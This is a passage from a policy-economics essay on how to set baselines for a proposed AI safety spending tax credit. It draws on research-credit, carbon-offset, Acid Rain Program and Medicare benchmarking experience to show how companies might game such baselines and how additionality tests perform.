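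A frontier developer could easily copy this, because companies postpone hiring and testing for many ordinary reasons and an auditor would struggle to tell the difference. Tax bills usually spend months in Congress, so the developer would have plenty of warning. Only a fairly cynical company would postpone tests it believed were urgent, but postponing a research project with no fixed date would be far easier to justify internally.

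A developer can also earn more by alternating high and low years of safety spending. If the baseline is last year's spending, a developer that spends $60m every year earns nothing. If it alternates between $100m and $20m, it still averages $60m but earns $20m in every high year. Using a three-year average as the baseline reduces that $20m to about $13.3m, and adding the half rule reduces it to $12.5m. Gupta and colleagues describe the same incentive in the 1981 credit, which encouraged companies to cut research for a couple of years to earn a larger credit afterwards.

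Swings this large are unrealistic for a safety team, because people who lose their jobs in a low year won't wait for the next high one. A developer can more easily change when it spends on computing power and outside contracts. It could run two years of large safety experiments in one year, or pay an outside testing company in January instead of December. Developers would probably shift payment dates rather than disrupt research, because moving an invoice by a month might not affect the work at all, and the gain is small compared with a leading developer's research budget.

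Moving staff between related companies is another way to escape a high baseline. Suppose Developer A has a baseline of $100m and transfers $50m of safety work to a new subsidiary with no spending history. If the tax office treats the two companies separately, the subsidiary could earn 25 percent of $50m, or $12.5m, even though neither company did any new safety work. Congress anticipated this in 1981. GAO notes that the law treats all companies under common control as one taxpayer and divides the credit among them, which removes the gain from the transfer.

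A safety credit could use the same rule. Without it, large developers could copy the trick by doing little more than signing new employment contracts. The rule would work less well where control is unclear. A developer might finance a separate safety start-up without controlling it, send it some researchers, and keep using their results. Some such arrangements would be useful, because outside researchers can be more independent, so the government couldn't assume that every transfer was a trick.

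### Refrigerant plants and a baseball stadium

Companies have manipulated baselines in other programmes, sometimes in ways other than moving costs around. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn carbon credits for reducing their emissions. Some of the largest projects were at factories that made a refrigerant called HCFC-22. The factories also produced HFC-23, a by-product that the scheme counted as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide. A factory that destroyed one tonne of HFC-23 could earn 11,700 credits.

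Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that destroying the waste gas would cost less than €100 million, while the factories would receive about €4.7 billion in credits for doing so. A factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, so it had a reason to produce more of the waste gas.

The scheme limited how much each factory could claim, based on its past refrigerant production and the share of waste gas, HFC-23, it generated. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. Refrigerant production also seemed to follow the scheme's limits more than demand. A hypothetical factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant would earn 2.34 million credits for destroying its waste gas if that gas equals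 2 percent of production, and 3.51 million if the factory lets the share rise to 3 percent. At €10 per credit, running the process badly would bring in another €11.7 million.

The comparison with AI does not hold for a credit based on spending, because a developer can't profit from creating a need for safety work when the credit pays only a quarter of the cost. It holds much better if the government pays for results and lets the developer produce the "before" measurement. For example, the reward might depend on how much safety training reduces a model's compliance with harmful requests. A careful developer removes dangerous material from the training data, so its model complies with 40 percent of harmful requests before safety training and 5 percent afterwards. A careless developer skips that step, and its model goes from 60 percent to 5 percent. The careless developer earns more for a final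 model that scores the same and may know more about how to cause harm. A frontier developer could easily raise its reward this way, since only it has access to the earlier version of the model.

The other case comes from electricity. Some grid operators pay customers to use less power at busy times, and measure each customer's reduction against a baseline. At the Camden Yards stadium complex in Baltimore, extra electricity use inflated the baseline and made the later reduction look larger than it was. In a 2013 settlement with the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission over this case, Enerwise, a company that enrolled customers in these programmes, agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and return $20,726.

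A developer could do something similar if it knew when the government would measure its baseline. It might switch off a filter that blocks dangerous requests, let the evaluators record a poor score, and turn the filter back on before the next test. This would probably be riskier than delaying a project, because computer logs could show when the filter was off and the developer would have trouble explaining why. The penalty in the Enerwise case was about 38 times the $20,726 returned. If that sum was the whole gain, a penalty that large would make such a scheme unprofitable even with a 3 percent chance of getting caught.

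## Separating caused safety work from work that would have happened anyway

A developer can receive a windfall without manipulating anything if the government underestimates what the developer would have spent on safety anyway. Organisations that certify carbon offsets face the same problem and have developed tests for it. A government could apply those tests to safety work, but the tests have a poor record with carbon offsets.

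### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose a developer would spend $100m on safety without a reward and $125m with a 25 percent credit, so the credit causes $25m of safety work. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer's spending doesn't affect later baselines.

| Baseline | Payment | Additional safety work | Public cost per additional dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (flat credit) | $31.25m | $25m | $1.25 |
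| $80m | $11.25m | $25m | $0.45 |
| $100m | $6.25m | $25m | $0.25 |
| $130m | $0 | $0 | No additional work |

As long as the developer claims the credit, the public cost per additional dollar is

c + c × (S₀ − B) / (S − S₀).

The government pays c for each additional dollar, and the rest of what it pays is windfall. With the flat credit, the windfall is $1 for every additional dollar. At that price, the government would do better to give $25m to independent researchers, if they could do equally useful work.

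The incentive disappears well before the baseline reaches $130m. Suppose that when the developer spends $100m on safety work, one more dollar of it is worth a dollar to the company, and that this value falls steadily to 75 cents at $125m. The extra $25m of work then costs the developer about $3.1m more than it is worth to the company. The credit covers that loss only if the baseline is below $112.5m. The government would pay 15 cents per dollar of additional work with a baseline of $110m, but would get no additional work with a baseline of $115m.

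This makes overestimating the baseline much worse than underestimating it. A baseline $20m too low costs the government an extra $5m, while one $20m too high loses all $25m of additional safety work. A government that is unsure should probably set the baseline low and accept some windfall payments.

### Is it required by law?

Carbon registries, the organisations that certify offsets, look for signs that a project needed the money. Under the main route at the American Carbon Registry, as Salzman and Weisbach describe it, a project must go beyond legal requirements and common practice in its industry and region, and must face a financial, technological or institutional barrier. The same test could be applied to an AI safety measure such as an external audit, in which an outside firm examines a developer's models and safeguards.

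The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not require an outside audit, although the accompanying voluntary code of practice generally calls for outside evaluation. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by disclosing that there were none. In California, an external audit would therefore go beyond what the law requires, but the published framework that ARI wants as a condition of its credit would not, because large developers there already have to produce one.

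A developer usually needs only one audit to satisfy several states, so a requirement in one large state can mean the audit would have happened anyway, even in states that don't require it. The tax authority would have to keep track of every state's rules, including Illinois's SB 315.

The date a requirement takes effect also matters. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Suppose a developer spends $1m a month on procedures the Act will require, and a 25 percent credit leads it to start three months early. Only $3m of that spending is additional. If the credit covers the whole first year of spending, the government pays 25 percent of $12m, or $3m, which is one dollar for each additional dollar of spending.

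It can also be hard to tell how much work a law requires. If a developer spends $8m on testing and a regulator would have accepted $5m worth, $3m goes beyond the law. But the AI Act doesn't give a dollar figure, and a developer claiming the credit would argue that the legal minimum is very low.

Work that passes the legal test may have happened anyway. The Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation group, sold offsets on 9,700 acres of its own land that it was almost certainly going to protect. California's regulator certified them because the law would have allowed logging there. Much of Developer A's safety research is similar, in that no law requires it but nobody expects A to stop.

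Salzman and Weisbach object that a legal test, which rewards only work the law does not require, "simply invites less regulation". If a developer spends $40m a year on voluntary audits and testing, a flat 25 percent credit pays it $10m a year. A law requiring the same work would end that payment without changing what the developer does, so the credit gives the developer a new reason to oppose the law. The government could keep paying for a few years after the law took effect, but those payments would be a windfall, because the developer would have to do the work anyway.

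### Does a promise count?

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because nobody can enforce the accord in court, if a signatory hires an auditor next year, the hire counts as voluntary under the legal test, even though the company had already promised to make it.

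According to Arbel, OpenAI fell far short of its 2023 pledge to give a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, so governments shouldn't assume that companies will keep such commitments.

Suppose a company promises to spend $100m a year on safety but would actually spend $10m without a credit. If the government uses the promise as the baseline, the company earns nothing for raising its spending to $60m. A rival that also started from $10m but made no promise would earn $12.5m for the same increase, so companies would soon stop making promises.

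If the government ignores the promise and sets the baseline at $10m, it pays $22.5m when the company spends the full $100m. This company was going to break its promise, so all $90m of the increase is additional and costs the public only 25 cents per dollar. Many people would still object to paying a company to keep its word. If the company had been going to keep its promise anyway, the whole $22.5m would have been windfall.

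A government could try to estimate p, the probability that the company would keep its promise without a reward. The expected counterfactual is then

p × $100m + (1 − p) × $10m.

If p is one quarter, this comes to $32.5m, and if p is three quarters, it comes to $77.5m. A company that spends $100m would earn $11.25m more with the lower figure, so companies could profit from a reputation for breaking promises. A better rule is to count a promise only when somebody can enforce it, for example through a contract. The government would pay some windfalls for unenforceable promises that companies were going to keep anyway, but no company would lose money by making such a promise.

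### Would it pay for itself?

The Clean Development Mechanism used a financial test for renewable energy projects. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, explain that applicants had to estimate a project's rate of return with and without the income from carbon credits. The project counted as additional if its return beat a benchmark only with that income.

An external audit might cost a developer $4m and bring in $3.5m of business from customers who want reassurance, for a loss of $500,000. A 25 percent credit adds $1m and turns the loss into a gain, so the audit passes the test for work caused by the credit. If the developer expected $4.2m of business, the audit would be profitable without the credit and would fail the test.

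The developer supplies the estimate and has an incentive to keep it low. Much of the benefit of safety work comes from avoiding accidents, which makes the estimate even harder to check. If an audit reduces the chance of a $500m loss by 1 percentage point, it is worth $5m to the developer and pays for itself. If it reduces the chance by half a point, it is worth $2.5m and doesn't. No tax inspector could tell which figure is right. Officials reviewing carbon projects struggled with much simpler cases. Calel and colleagues report that applicants often relied on subjective arguments or left out the underlying data, and that officials couldn't verify even the detailed calculations.

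The American Carbon Registry accepts a technological or institutional barrier instead of a financial one. Almost any safety project would qualify by that rule, because a developer can truthfully say that it is short of specialists or that its product teams want the same engineers.

The financial test may work better for whole categories of work than for single projects. The US orphan drug credit covers research on diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It also covers research on more common diseases if the company cannot reasonably expect to recover its costs. Salzman and Weisbach see this second condition as close to an additionality test. A safety credit could similarly exclude work that customers already pay for, such as making a chatbot more reliable, and cover research on dangers to people who will never be customers.

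### Is it common practice?

Verra, the largest registry, has a numerical version of the common-practice test. Under one of its methods, an activity can qualify if it has reached no more than 5 percent of its maximum potential adoption.

This makes sense for an activity that thousands of farms might take up, but there are very few leading AI developers. If there are ten, an external audit of just one brings adoption to 10 percent and makes audits ineligible for everyone. With a 50 percent limit, the government would pay the first five developers, which were probably the most willing anyway, and refuse the other five, which might still need persuading.

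Developers would also argue about what counts as the same practice. One may give an external auditor a week with a finished model, while another lets one work inside the company for months. If the government treats both audits as the same practice, it can't reward the first developer for switching to the more thorough kind.

### What the tests let through in India

Calel and colleagues checked the Clean Development Mechanism's decisions on wind farms in India. They collected data on 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered to receive carbon credits. They compared each registered farm with unregistered ones built in the same state and year, rather than estimating each farm's profit. They concluded that a registered farm would probably have gone ahead without the credits if it was at least as large as an unregistered one and its location was at least as windy and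 at least as close to the electricity grid.

For example, a wind farm registered for carbon credits at Jangi in Gujarat had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. A company built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away at Surajbari in the same year without credits. The smaller farm's site was less windy and three miles farther from the nearest substation. If the Surajbari farm was worth building without credits, the Jangi farm almost certainly was too.

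By this method, 257 of the 476 registered farms didn't need the credits, and they accounted for 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. The real share is probably higher, because the method catches only the obvious cases. A lottery for registrations would have given fewer credits to farms that didn't need them. The method assumes that no hidden difference made the smaller farms more profitable, but the result held when the researchers compared farms within the same village or with the same turbine manufacturer. They had also chosen a country where experts expected the scheme to work well.

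This approach avoids asking companies about their own finances, which makes it attractive for AI. If a small developer with few customers paid for an external audit without a credit, a large developer with more to lose would probably have paid for one too. But the approach needs comparable companies that receive no reward. Calel and colleagues couldn't use it in China because they found no wind farms there without support from the scheme. A national safety credit open to every developer would create the same problem, so the government would need to record what developers were doing before the credit began.

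Results for other kinds of carbon project are also poor. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits ever issued. It estimated that less than 16 percent of these projects' credits represented real emission reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
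|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant plants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

The 16 percent figure is not the share of projects that were additional, because a cookstove programme may give people stoves they would never have bought and still claim far too large a saving from each one. The average also covers only the projects researchers happened to study, so it may not hold for the other four fifths of credits.

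HFC-23 projects ranked best even though some factories produced extra waste gas to earn more credits. They probably ranked best because destroying the gas earned a factory nothing except the credits, whereas a wind farm also sells electricity. This is another reason to focus safety credits on work with no commercial value.

### Who claims first

A baseline that is right on average can still fail when companies choose whether to take part. Suppose the government gives five developers the same $100m baseline and a 25 percent credit. Without the credit, each would spend between $80m and $120m, averaging $100m across the five. A developer that claimed the credit would spend $25m more, at a net cost to itself of about $3.1m, as in the earlier example, plus $1m for paperwork.

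| Spending without the credit | Spending if it claims | Credit | Gain from claiming | Does it claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80m | $105m | $1.25m | −$2.9m | No |
| $90m | $115m | $3.75m | −$0.4m | No |
| $100m | $125m | $6.25m | $2.1m | Yes |
| $110m | $135m | $8.75m | $4.6m | Yes |
| $120m | $145m | $11.25m | $7.1m | Yes |

The three developers that claim would have spent $110m on average anyway, so their baseline is $10m too low on average. The government pays $26.25m for $75m of additional work, or 35 cents per dollar. If each developer had an accurate baseline, all five would claim and the government would get $125m of additional work at 25 cents per dollar. Economists call this problem adverse selection, because the companies with the most generous baselines are the most eager to take part.

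The US Acid Rain Program provided a clear example. From 1995, it required the 263 dirtiest large generating units at power plants to hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Other units could volunteer to join early and receive allowances based on their emissions in the late 1980s. If a unit emitted less than its allowances covered, its owner could sell the spare allowances or use them at a dirtier plant.

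Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, studied who volunteered. In the 1998 working-paper version, 182 of 620 eligible units joined.

| Sulphur dioxide emissions (thousand tons) | Units that joined | Eligible units that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,377 | 2,104 |
| 1990 | 1,272 | 2,386 |
| 1993 | 973 | 2,505 |
| 1995 | 853 | 2,884 |

The units that joined had already cut their emissions a lot by 1993, before joining could have affected them. The main reason was that railways had begun charging less to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, so many plants switched to it to save money. This made the units' old emissions a generous baseline. The regulator had tried to prevent this by using the lowest of four past or permitted emission rates for each unit, but none of the four reflected the cheaper coal.

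Montero used changes in emission rates at similar units to estimate that the volunteers would have emitted about 1,079,000 tons in 1995 if they hadn't joined. They received 1,329,000 allowances, so about 250,000 of these were for reductions that would have happened anyway. The volunteers also made real cuts of about 226,000 tons, although the uncertainty was large (between 74,000 and 378,000 tons).

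Those cuts saved roughly $17m because they cost about $55 a ton, compared with an allowance price of $129. The excess allowances saved other plants another $32m by letting them pollute more, but the extra pollution did about $51m of harm in present value. The net loss was about $2m, with a 95 percent interval from a $25m loss to a $21m gain, so Montero's data can't show whether the voluntary option did more good than harm. This estimate also assumes that each ton of pollution does $300 of damage. With the government's own much higher figure, the loss could reach several hundred million dollars.

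Similarly, measuring a developer's safety spending against its own past spending would be unintentionally generous if its next model needs much more testing than its last one.

Selection is especially likely to favour fast-growing companies. In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), the economists Chen, Ryan and Xu summarise their finding that emissions rose by 49 percent over four years at Chinese manufacturers that sold offsets, although the companies had forecast a 20 percent fall. Emissions rose by 25 percent at companies that applied but weren't registered. In their model, selection explains about 70 percent of the increase at the registered companies, because growing companies were more likely to apply and win approval. The rest came from new equipment, which made production more efficient and encouraged the companies to expand.

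### Why most subsidies skip the test

Salzman and Weisbach think critics hold offsets to a standard that governments rarely apply to anything else. Medicare costs $1.2 trillion a year, and nobody checks whether its patients would otherwise have bought their own insurance. Owners of clean power plants can claim American tax credits without proving that they needed them. Governments mostly require case-by-case proof only for benefits that replace wages, such as unemployment insurance, where claimants have to show that they are looking for work. Critics call even these checks intrusive and expensive.

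Most programmes use something simpler than a counterfactual test. Some accept that they will reward people who would have acted anyway, and in a few this is seen as an advantage, because a benefit that reaches the middle class is politically safer. Others use a rough proxy, such as an income limit. On this view, it would be odd to make an AI developer prove that it would not have commissioned an audit without the reward, when solar farm owners face no such requirement.

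But Salzman and Weisbach don't recommend dropping the tests for offsets. How strict a test should be depends on how much work could qualify even though it would have happened anyway. They argue that few builders are waiting to put up cheap housing without help, whereas the owners of almost every forest could claim to be storing carbon. AI safety is somewhere in between, because developers currently do a limited amount of safety work but could make it look much larger by relabelling other research.

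The cost of testing also matters. Salzman and Weisbach cite an estimate, about ten years old, that administrative and related costs for forest offset projects ranged from 30 to 270 percent of the projects' income. Approval accounted for 8 to 50 percent of those costs. For AI, testing would cost less relative to the amounts claimed, because claims would be fewer and larger. A $500,000 investigation of a $25m claim would cost 2 percent of the claim. A tax authority would also have a reason to test claims, since it loses money on every windfall, whereas neither the buyer nor the seller of an offset has a reason to care whether the reduction is additional.

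Salzman and Weisbach also suggest discounting. If half of a certain type of offset is probably not additional, a company could have to store two tons of carbon to earn one ton of credit. A safety credit could similarly be halved from 25 to 12.5 percent. This would halve the windfall, but it could also make selection worse, because developers that need 25 percent to go ahead with an audit would drop out, while those that were going to commission one anyway would accept any payment.

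### Cash rewards and credits that permit risk

Salzman and Weisbach see the difference between offsets and other subsidies as largely a matter of framing. A housing credit for a building that would have gone up anyway leaves someone without a home, just as a bad offset leaves more carbon in the air. But an offset also entitles its buyer to pollute more, while a housing credit doesn't entitle anybody to knock down other homes. Calel and colleagues make this distinction, and estimate that the unnecessary credits for Indian wind farms raised global emissions by 28 million tonnes, assuming that regulated companies used them. The other registered farms could have made up for this only if each of their credits stood for 2.12 tonnes of real reductions instead of one.

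The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose risk can be measured in units and a regulator limits one developer to 100. A second developer, which the limit doesn't cover, reduces its risk from 50 units to 40. The government could pay the second developer cash for the 10-unit reduction, or give it 10 credits to sell to the first developer, which would use them to exceed its limit.

| Total risk | The second developer would have cut its risk anyway | It cuts its risk only because of the reward |
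|---|---|---|
| No reward | 140 | 150 |
| Cash reward | 140 | 140 |
| Credits that permit risk elsewhere | 150 | 150 |

If the reduction would have happened anyway, the cash reward wastes money but leaves total risk at 140, while the credits raise it to 150. If the reduction is additional, the credits leave total risk unchanged and only let the two developers reach that total more cheaply. A government that can't test additionality well should therefore be much more cautious about credits than about cash.

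Trading is also harder to justify for AI than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so a cut in one place can make up for an increase in another. AI risk has no such common unit. Better protection against privacy leaks at one company does not offset a greater danger of biological weapons at another.

Cash also carries some risk, because it can encourage a company to expand. VoxDev's account of Chinese factories has a plausible parallel in AI. If a credit pays for automated testing that makes each release cheaper, a developer may release three models a year instead of one. Total risk could then rise even if each model is safer than before.

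Rewards other than cash and tradable credits can also permit more risk. Arbel suggests an "AI Safety Charter" that would give leading companies priority for government contracts, faster security clearances, access to government data and streamlined regulatory compliance. If a developer wins contract priority through an audit it would have commissioned anyway, the government gives away an advantage and gets no additional safety work in return. If the reward is lighter regulatory checks, the public also loses some regulatory scrutiny.

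## Baselines that do not rest only on a developer's own past

A government could set the baseline at a developer's spending in one fixed past year instead of the previous year, use the same baseline for every developer, mix the two, or give each developer whichever baseline pays it more. The credit is still 25 percent of spending above the baseline. In the table, L is what the developer spent in the last year before the credit began, and M is a common benchmark of $55m, the average of what Developers A and B spent that year.

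| Rule | Baseline | Developer A earns | Developer B earns | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen own history | L | $2.5m | $12.5m | $15m |
| Common benchmark | M | $13.75m | $1.25m | $15m |
| Equal blend | ½L + ½M | $8.1m | $6.9m | $15m |
| Better of the two | The lower of L and M | $13.75m | $12.5m | $26.25m |

The first three rules cost the same because the two developers' baselines add up to $110m under each, so they differ only in how they divide the money.

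Freezing the baseline, as Congress largely did for the research credit in 1989, removes the ratchet, so a developer above its baseline earns the full 25 cents on its next dollar. But it also makes B's advantage permanent. If A keeps spending $110m a year and B $60m, B earns $10m more than A every year, or $100m more over a ten-year credit, because of what the two companies spent in a single year.

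The common benchmark gives most of the money to A and does not penalize it for having started early. It also keeps the full incentive for any developer above $55m. But if A would have spent $90m without the credit, $8.75m of its $13.75m is windfall. A developer far below the benchmark has almost no incentive to spend more. If B had planned to spend $10m again, raising that to $60m would have cost it an extra $50m and earned it $1.25m.

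A blend puts a weight w on the benchmark, so the baseline is

(1 − w) × L + w × M.

Using a weighted average of L and the benchmark reduces both problems but removes neither. It also weakens the ratchet effect if the government updates L every year and the benchmark stays fixed. At an interest rate of 10 percent, equal weights give an effective credit rate of about 13.6 percent, compared with 2.3 percent when the baseline is last year's spending alone.

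The better-of rule gives A credit for its level and B credit for its improvement. It limits the ratchet even with yearly updating, because no developer's baseline can rise above $55m. A developer that always spends more than that keeps the full incentive. The obvious objection is that the rule costs more, since if L and M are both rough estimates of the counterfactual, the lower of the two will usually be too low. A government with only $15m to spend could cut the rate to about 14.3 percent, which would give A $7.9m and B $7.1m. I think the extra cost is reasonable, because a baseline that is too high does more damage than one that is too low.

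### Points for achievement and points for improvement

Medicare has a better-of rule for hospitals. In its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, holds back 2 percent of hospitals' basic payments for inpatient stays. It then pays all of that money back to hospitals according to their scores on measures such as death rates, infections and patient surveys. The payment system that the program adjusts covers about 3,100 hospitals, according to CMS's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program*.

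The current scoring rules are in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (2026), part of the online edition of American federal regulations. For most measures, CMS looks at how all hospitals performed in an earlier period. The median becomes the threshold, T, and the average of the top tenth becomes the benchmark, M. If P is a hospital's performance now and L is its own performance in the earlier period, then

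achievement points = 9 × (P − T)/(M − T) + 0.5

improvement points = 10 × (P − L)/(M − L) − 0.5.

CMS rounds each result to a whole number and uses the higher one. A hospital below the threshold gets no achievement points, and one that has not improved gets no improvement points. A hospital at or above the benchmark gets 10 points regardless of its past. Suppose the threshold is 80 and the benchmark is 95.

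| Invented hospital | Earlier score | Score now | Achievement | Improvement | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 88 | 92 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| South | 50 | 75 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| West | 92 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

West got slightly worse and still scores higher than South, which improved by 25 points. This gives West a reason to stay good, which an own-history baseline wouldn't, though anyone who thinks a reward should pay for change will dislike it. South also gets something for its effort, unlike the weakest medical groups in PacifiCare's bonus scheme.

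CMS has to set the threshold and the benchmark at least 60 days before the period it will score, so hospitals know their targets in advance and a rival's improvement during the scored period can't change those targets. The exception is a cost measure, for which CMS calculates both figures from the scored period, so hospitals learn the target only afterwards.

A target from an earlier period eventually becomes too easy. CMS can drop a measure as "topped out" when the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable and hospitals' scores vary very little. AI safety tests would probably reach that point much faster than hospital measures. CMS also doesn't score a hospital's death rate if it is based on fewer than 25 cases, since chance could decide the result with so few patients. A reward for AI safety results would need a similar minimum, perhaps on the number of independent test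 runs.

The evidence that hospitals respond to these incentives is weak. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, compared hospitals in the programme with small rural hospitals outside it. Care processes and patients' experience did not improve significantly more at the hospitals in the programme. The money at stake was small, since CMS held back 1 percent of payments at first and reached 2 percent only in the 2017 fiscal year. A 25 percent credit would be a much larger incentive for a safety team, so the hospital result suggests that the formula may have little effect on its own, but it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to more money.

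### Giving back part of past success

The Medicare Shared Savings Program has struggled with the ratchet effect for years. It pays accountable care organizations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that take joint responsibility for a set of Medicare patients. According to CMS's *Shared Savings and Losses, Assignment and Quality Performance Standard Methodology* (2026), an ACO receives part of the savings if it meets a quality standard and its patients cost less than a benchmark by at least a minimum rate. Some ACOs must also pay part of the loss if their patients cost too much. A high benchmark therefore favors the ACO, unlike in a safety credit, where a low baseline favors the developer.

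The benchmark starts from what the ACO's own patients cost in past years. *Medicare Shared Savings Program Proposed Updates* (2022), by the actuarial consultancy Wakely, describes CMS's worry that an ACO has to beat its own earlier results when its agreement ends and CMS calculates a new benchmark from the years of that agreement.

CMS has tried two remedies. The first was to bring in the region. CMS (2016) began phasing regional spending into the benchmarks of ACOs that were starting a second or later agreement. If H is the ACO's own past cost per patient and R is the regional figure, the adjusted benchmark is

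H + w × (R − H).

The second remedy, for agreements starting in 2024 or later, returns part of the earlier savings. Under eCFR's *Calculating the prior savings adjustment to the historical benchmark* (2026), CMS averages the ACO's savings per patient over the three years before the new agreement and adds half of that average to the benchmark, up to 5 percent of national spending per patient.

Both rules change in 2027, according to Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026). CMS will return 75 percent of earlier savings instead of 50. It will also reduce the maximum regional weight from 50 to 35 percent, starting with the second agreement, for low-spending ACOs in the ENHANCED track, which has the most risk and reward.

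Suppose an ACO had a benchmark of $12,000 and its patients cost $11,400 in each of the last three years. The regional figure is also $12,000, and there is no inflation.

| Adjustment | New benchmark per patient |
|---|---|
| None | $11,400 |
| Regional, weight of 35% | $11,610 |
| Regional, weight of 50% | $11,700 |
| Half of earlier savings returned | $11,700 |
| Three quarters of earlier savings returned | $11,850 |

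CMS uses the larger of the regional and prior savings adjustments rather than adding them, so the programme combines a blended baseline with a better-of rule.

A safety credit could copy the second remedy. For example, a 25 percent credit could last ten years, with a baseline that the government freezes for five years and then resets to the developer's average spending over the last three years. Freezing alone doesn't solve the problem, because an extra dollar spent in year five raises the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next five years, and the developer loses more credit than it gained. The government could reduce this loss by subtracting from the new baseline part of the average amount by which the developer exceeded the old one. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the effective credit rates are as follows.

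| Year of the extra dollar | Nothing returned | Half returned | Three quarters returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | −1.1% | 11.9% | 18.5% |
| 4 | −3.7% | 10.6% | 17.8% |
| 5 | −6.6% | 9.2% | 17.1% |

If none of the excess were returned, a developer above its baseline would have a reason to put safety projects into the first two years and then cut back. Returning three quarters of the excess removes most of that distortion but increases the windfall after the reset. If B stays at $60m for the whole of the first period, its new baseline is $60m less three quarters of its $50m excess, or $22.5m, and it earns $9.4m a year for doing what it already does.

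### Who takes part, and on what terms

Participation in the Shared Savings Program is voluntary, so CMS also has to set benchmarks attractive enough to keep ACOs in it. The program had 477 ACOs in January 2025, according to CMS (2025), and Legal 500 gives a figure of 511, with 12.6 million patients, for November 2026. CMS expects the 2027 changes to bring in up to a million more patients in an average year and to raise its payments to ACOs, net of losses, by about $1.1 billion a year.

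CMS says that 75 percent of the 476 ACOs in the programme earned payments for 2024 and that Medicare saved about $2.5 billion after those payments. *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports savings of $2.5 billion for 2025, the programme's highest so far.

But CMS measures these savings against the benchmarks, so a generous benchmark makes them look larger. Suppose the ACO with a $12,000 benchmark and costs of $11,400 would have had costs of $11,500 without the programme. CMS would record savings of $600 per patient, although the programme caused only $100. If the ACO keeps 75 percent of the recorded savings, Medicare pays $450 for a saving of $100. A government would make the same mistake if it added up developers' spending above their baselines and reported the total as "additional safety spending".

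Better terms for some ACOs also change who joins. Lyu, Chernew and McWilliams (2023) found in *Benchmarking Changes and Selective Participation in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* that, after regional spending entered the benchmarks, membership shifted towards providers whose spending was already low for their region. Those providers could beat a regional benchmark without changing much. A common benchmark for AI safety would attract developers like A for the same reason.

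CMS has seen a similar pattern across the programme's tracks. *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that ACOs in Level E of the BASIC track, which kept 50 percent of their savings, saved Medicare more than those in the ENHANCED track, which kept 75 percent. Fewer ACOs chose Level E, and CMS is now raising Level E's share to 60 percent. Because different ACOs chose each track, the comparison doesn't prove that the ENHANCED terms made ACOs perform worse. It does suggest that a government should work out which developers would pick each baseline before letting them choose.

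ACO REACH, a related Medicare scheme, blends an ACO's own history with regional spending using explicit weights. CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update* raised the weight on own history for standard ACOs from 55 to 60 percent. With the 2026 weights, A's baseline would be $82m and B's $28m, so A would earn $7m and B $8m. CMS has been adjusting weights like these in both directions for a decade, so we shouldn't expect the weights in a safety credit to be right the first time.

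### Benchmarks built from rivals

According to Wakely, CMS is also concerned that an ACO's own spending affects the regional figure used to judge it. If an ACO treats 40 percent of the patients in a region and saves $100 on each, the regional average falls by $40.

The same happens if a government uses this year's average safety spending as the baseline for every developer. With N developers, an extra dollar from one of them raises the average by 1/N of a dollar, so its incentive is

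c × (1 − 1/N).

With five developers, a 25 percent credit is worth 20 percent. With only A and B, it is worth 12.5 percent.

The government can repair this by leaving each developer out of its own average. Shleifer (1985) used this idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*. In his main model, a regulator bases each company's price on the costs of other, identical companies. A company's own costs don't affect its price, so it keeps the whole gain from reducing them, and every company ends up choosing the efficient amount of cost-cutting. Applied to this year's spending, the rule would give A a baseline of $60m and B a baseline of $110m, so A would earn $12.5m and B would earn nothing.

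A company in Shleifer's model loses money if its costs are higher than the others', whereas a tax credit cannot fall below zero. This difference matters a lot when developers are similar. Suppose five developers would each spend $100m without a reward and $125m with a 25 percent credit. Suppose again that the increase costs each of them about $3.1m more than it is worth to them. If all five spent $125m, each would have a baseline of $125m and earn no credit. Any one of them could then go back to $100m and save $3.1m. The increase pays only while the other four average less than $112.5m, so only two or three of the five would make it.

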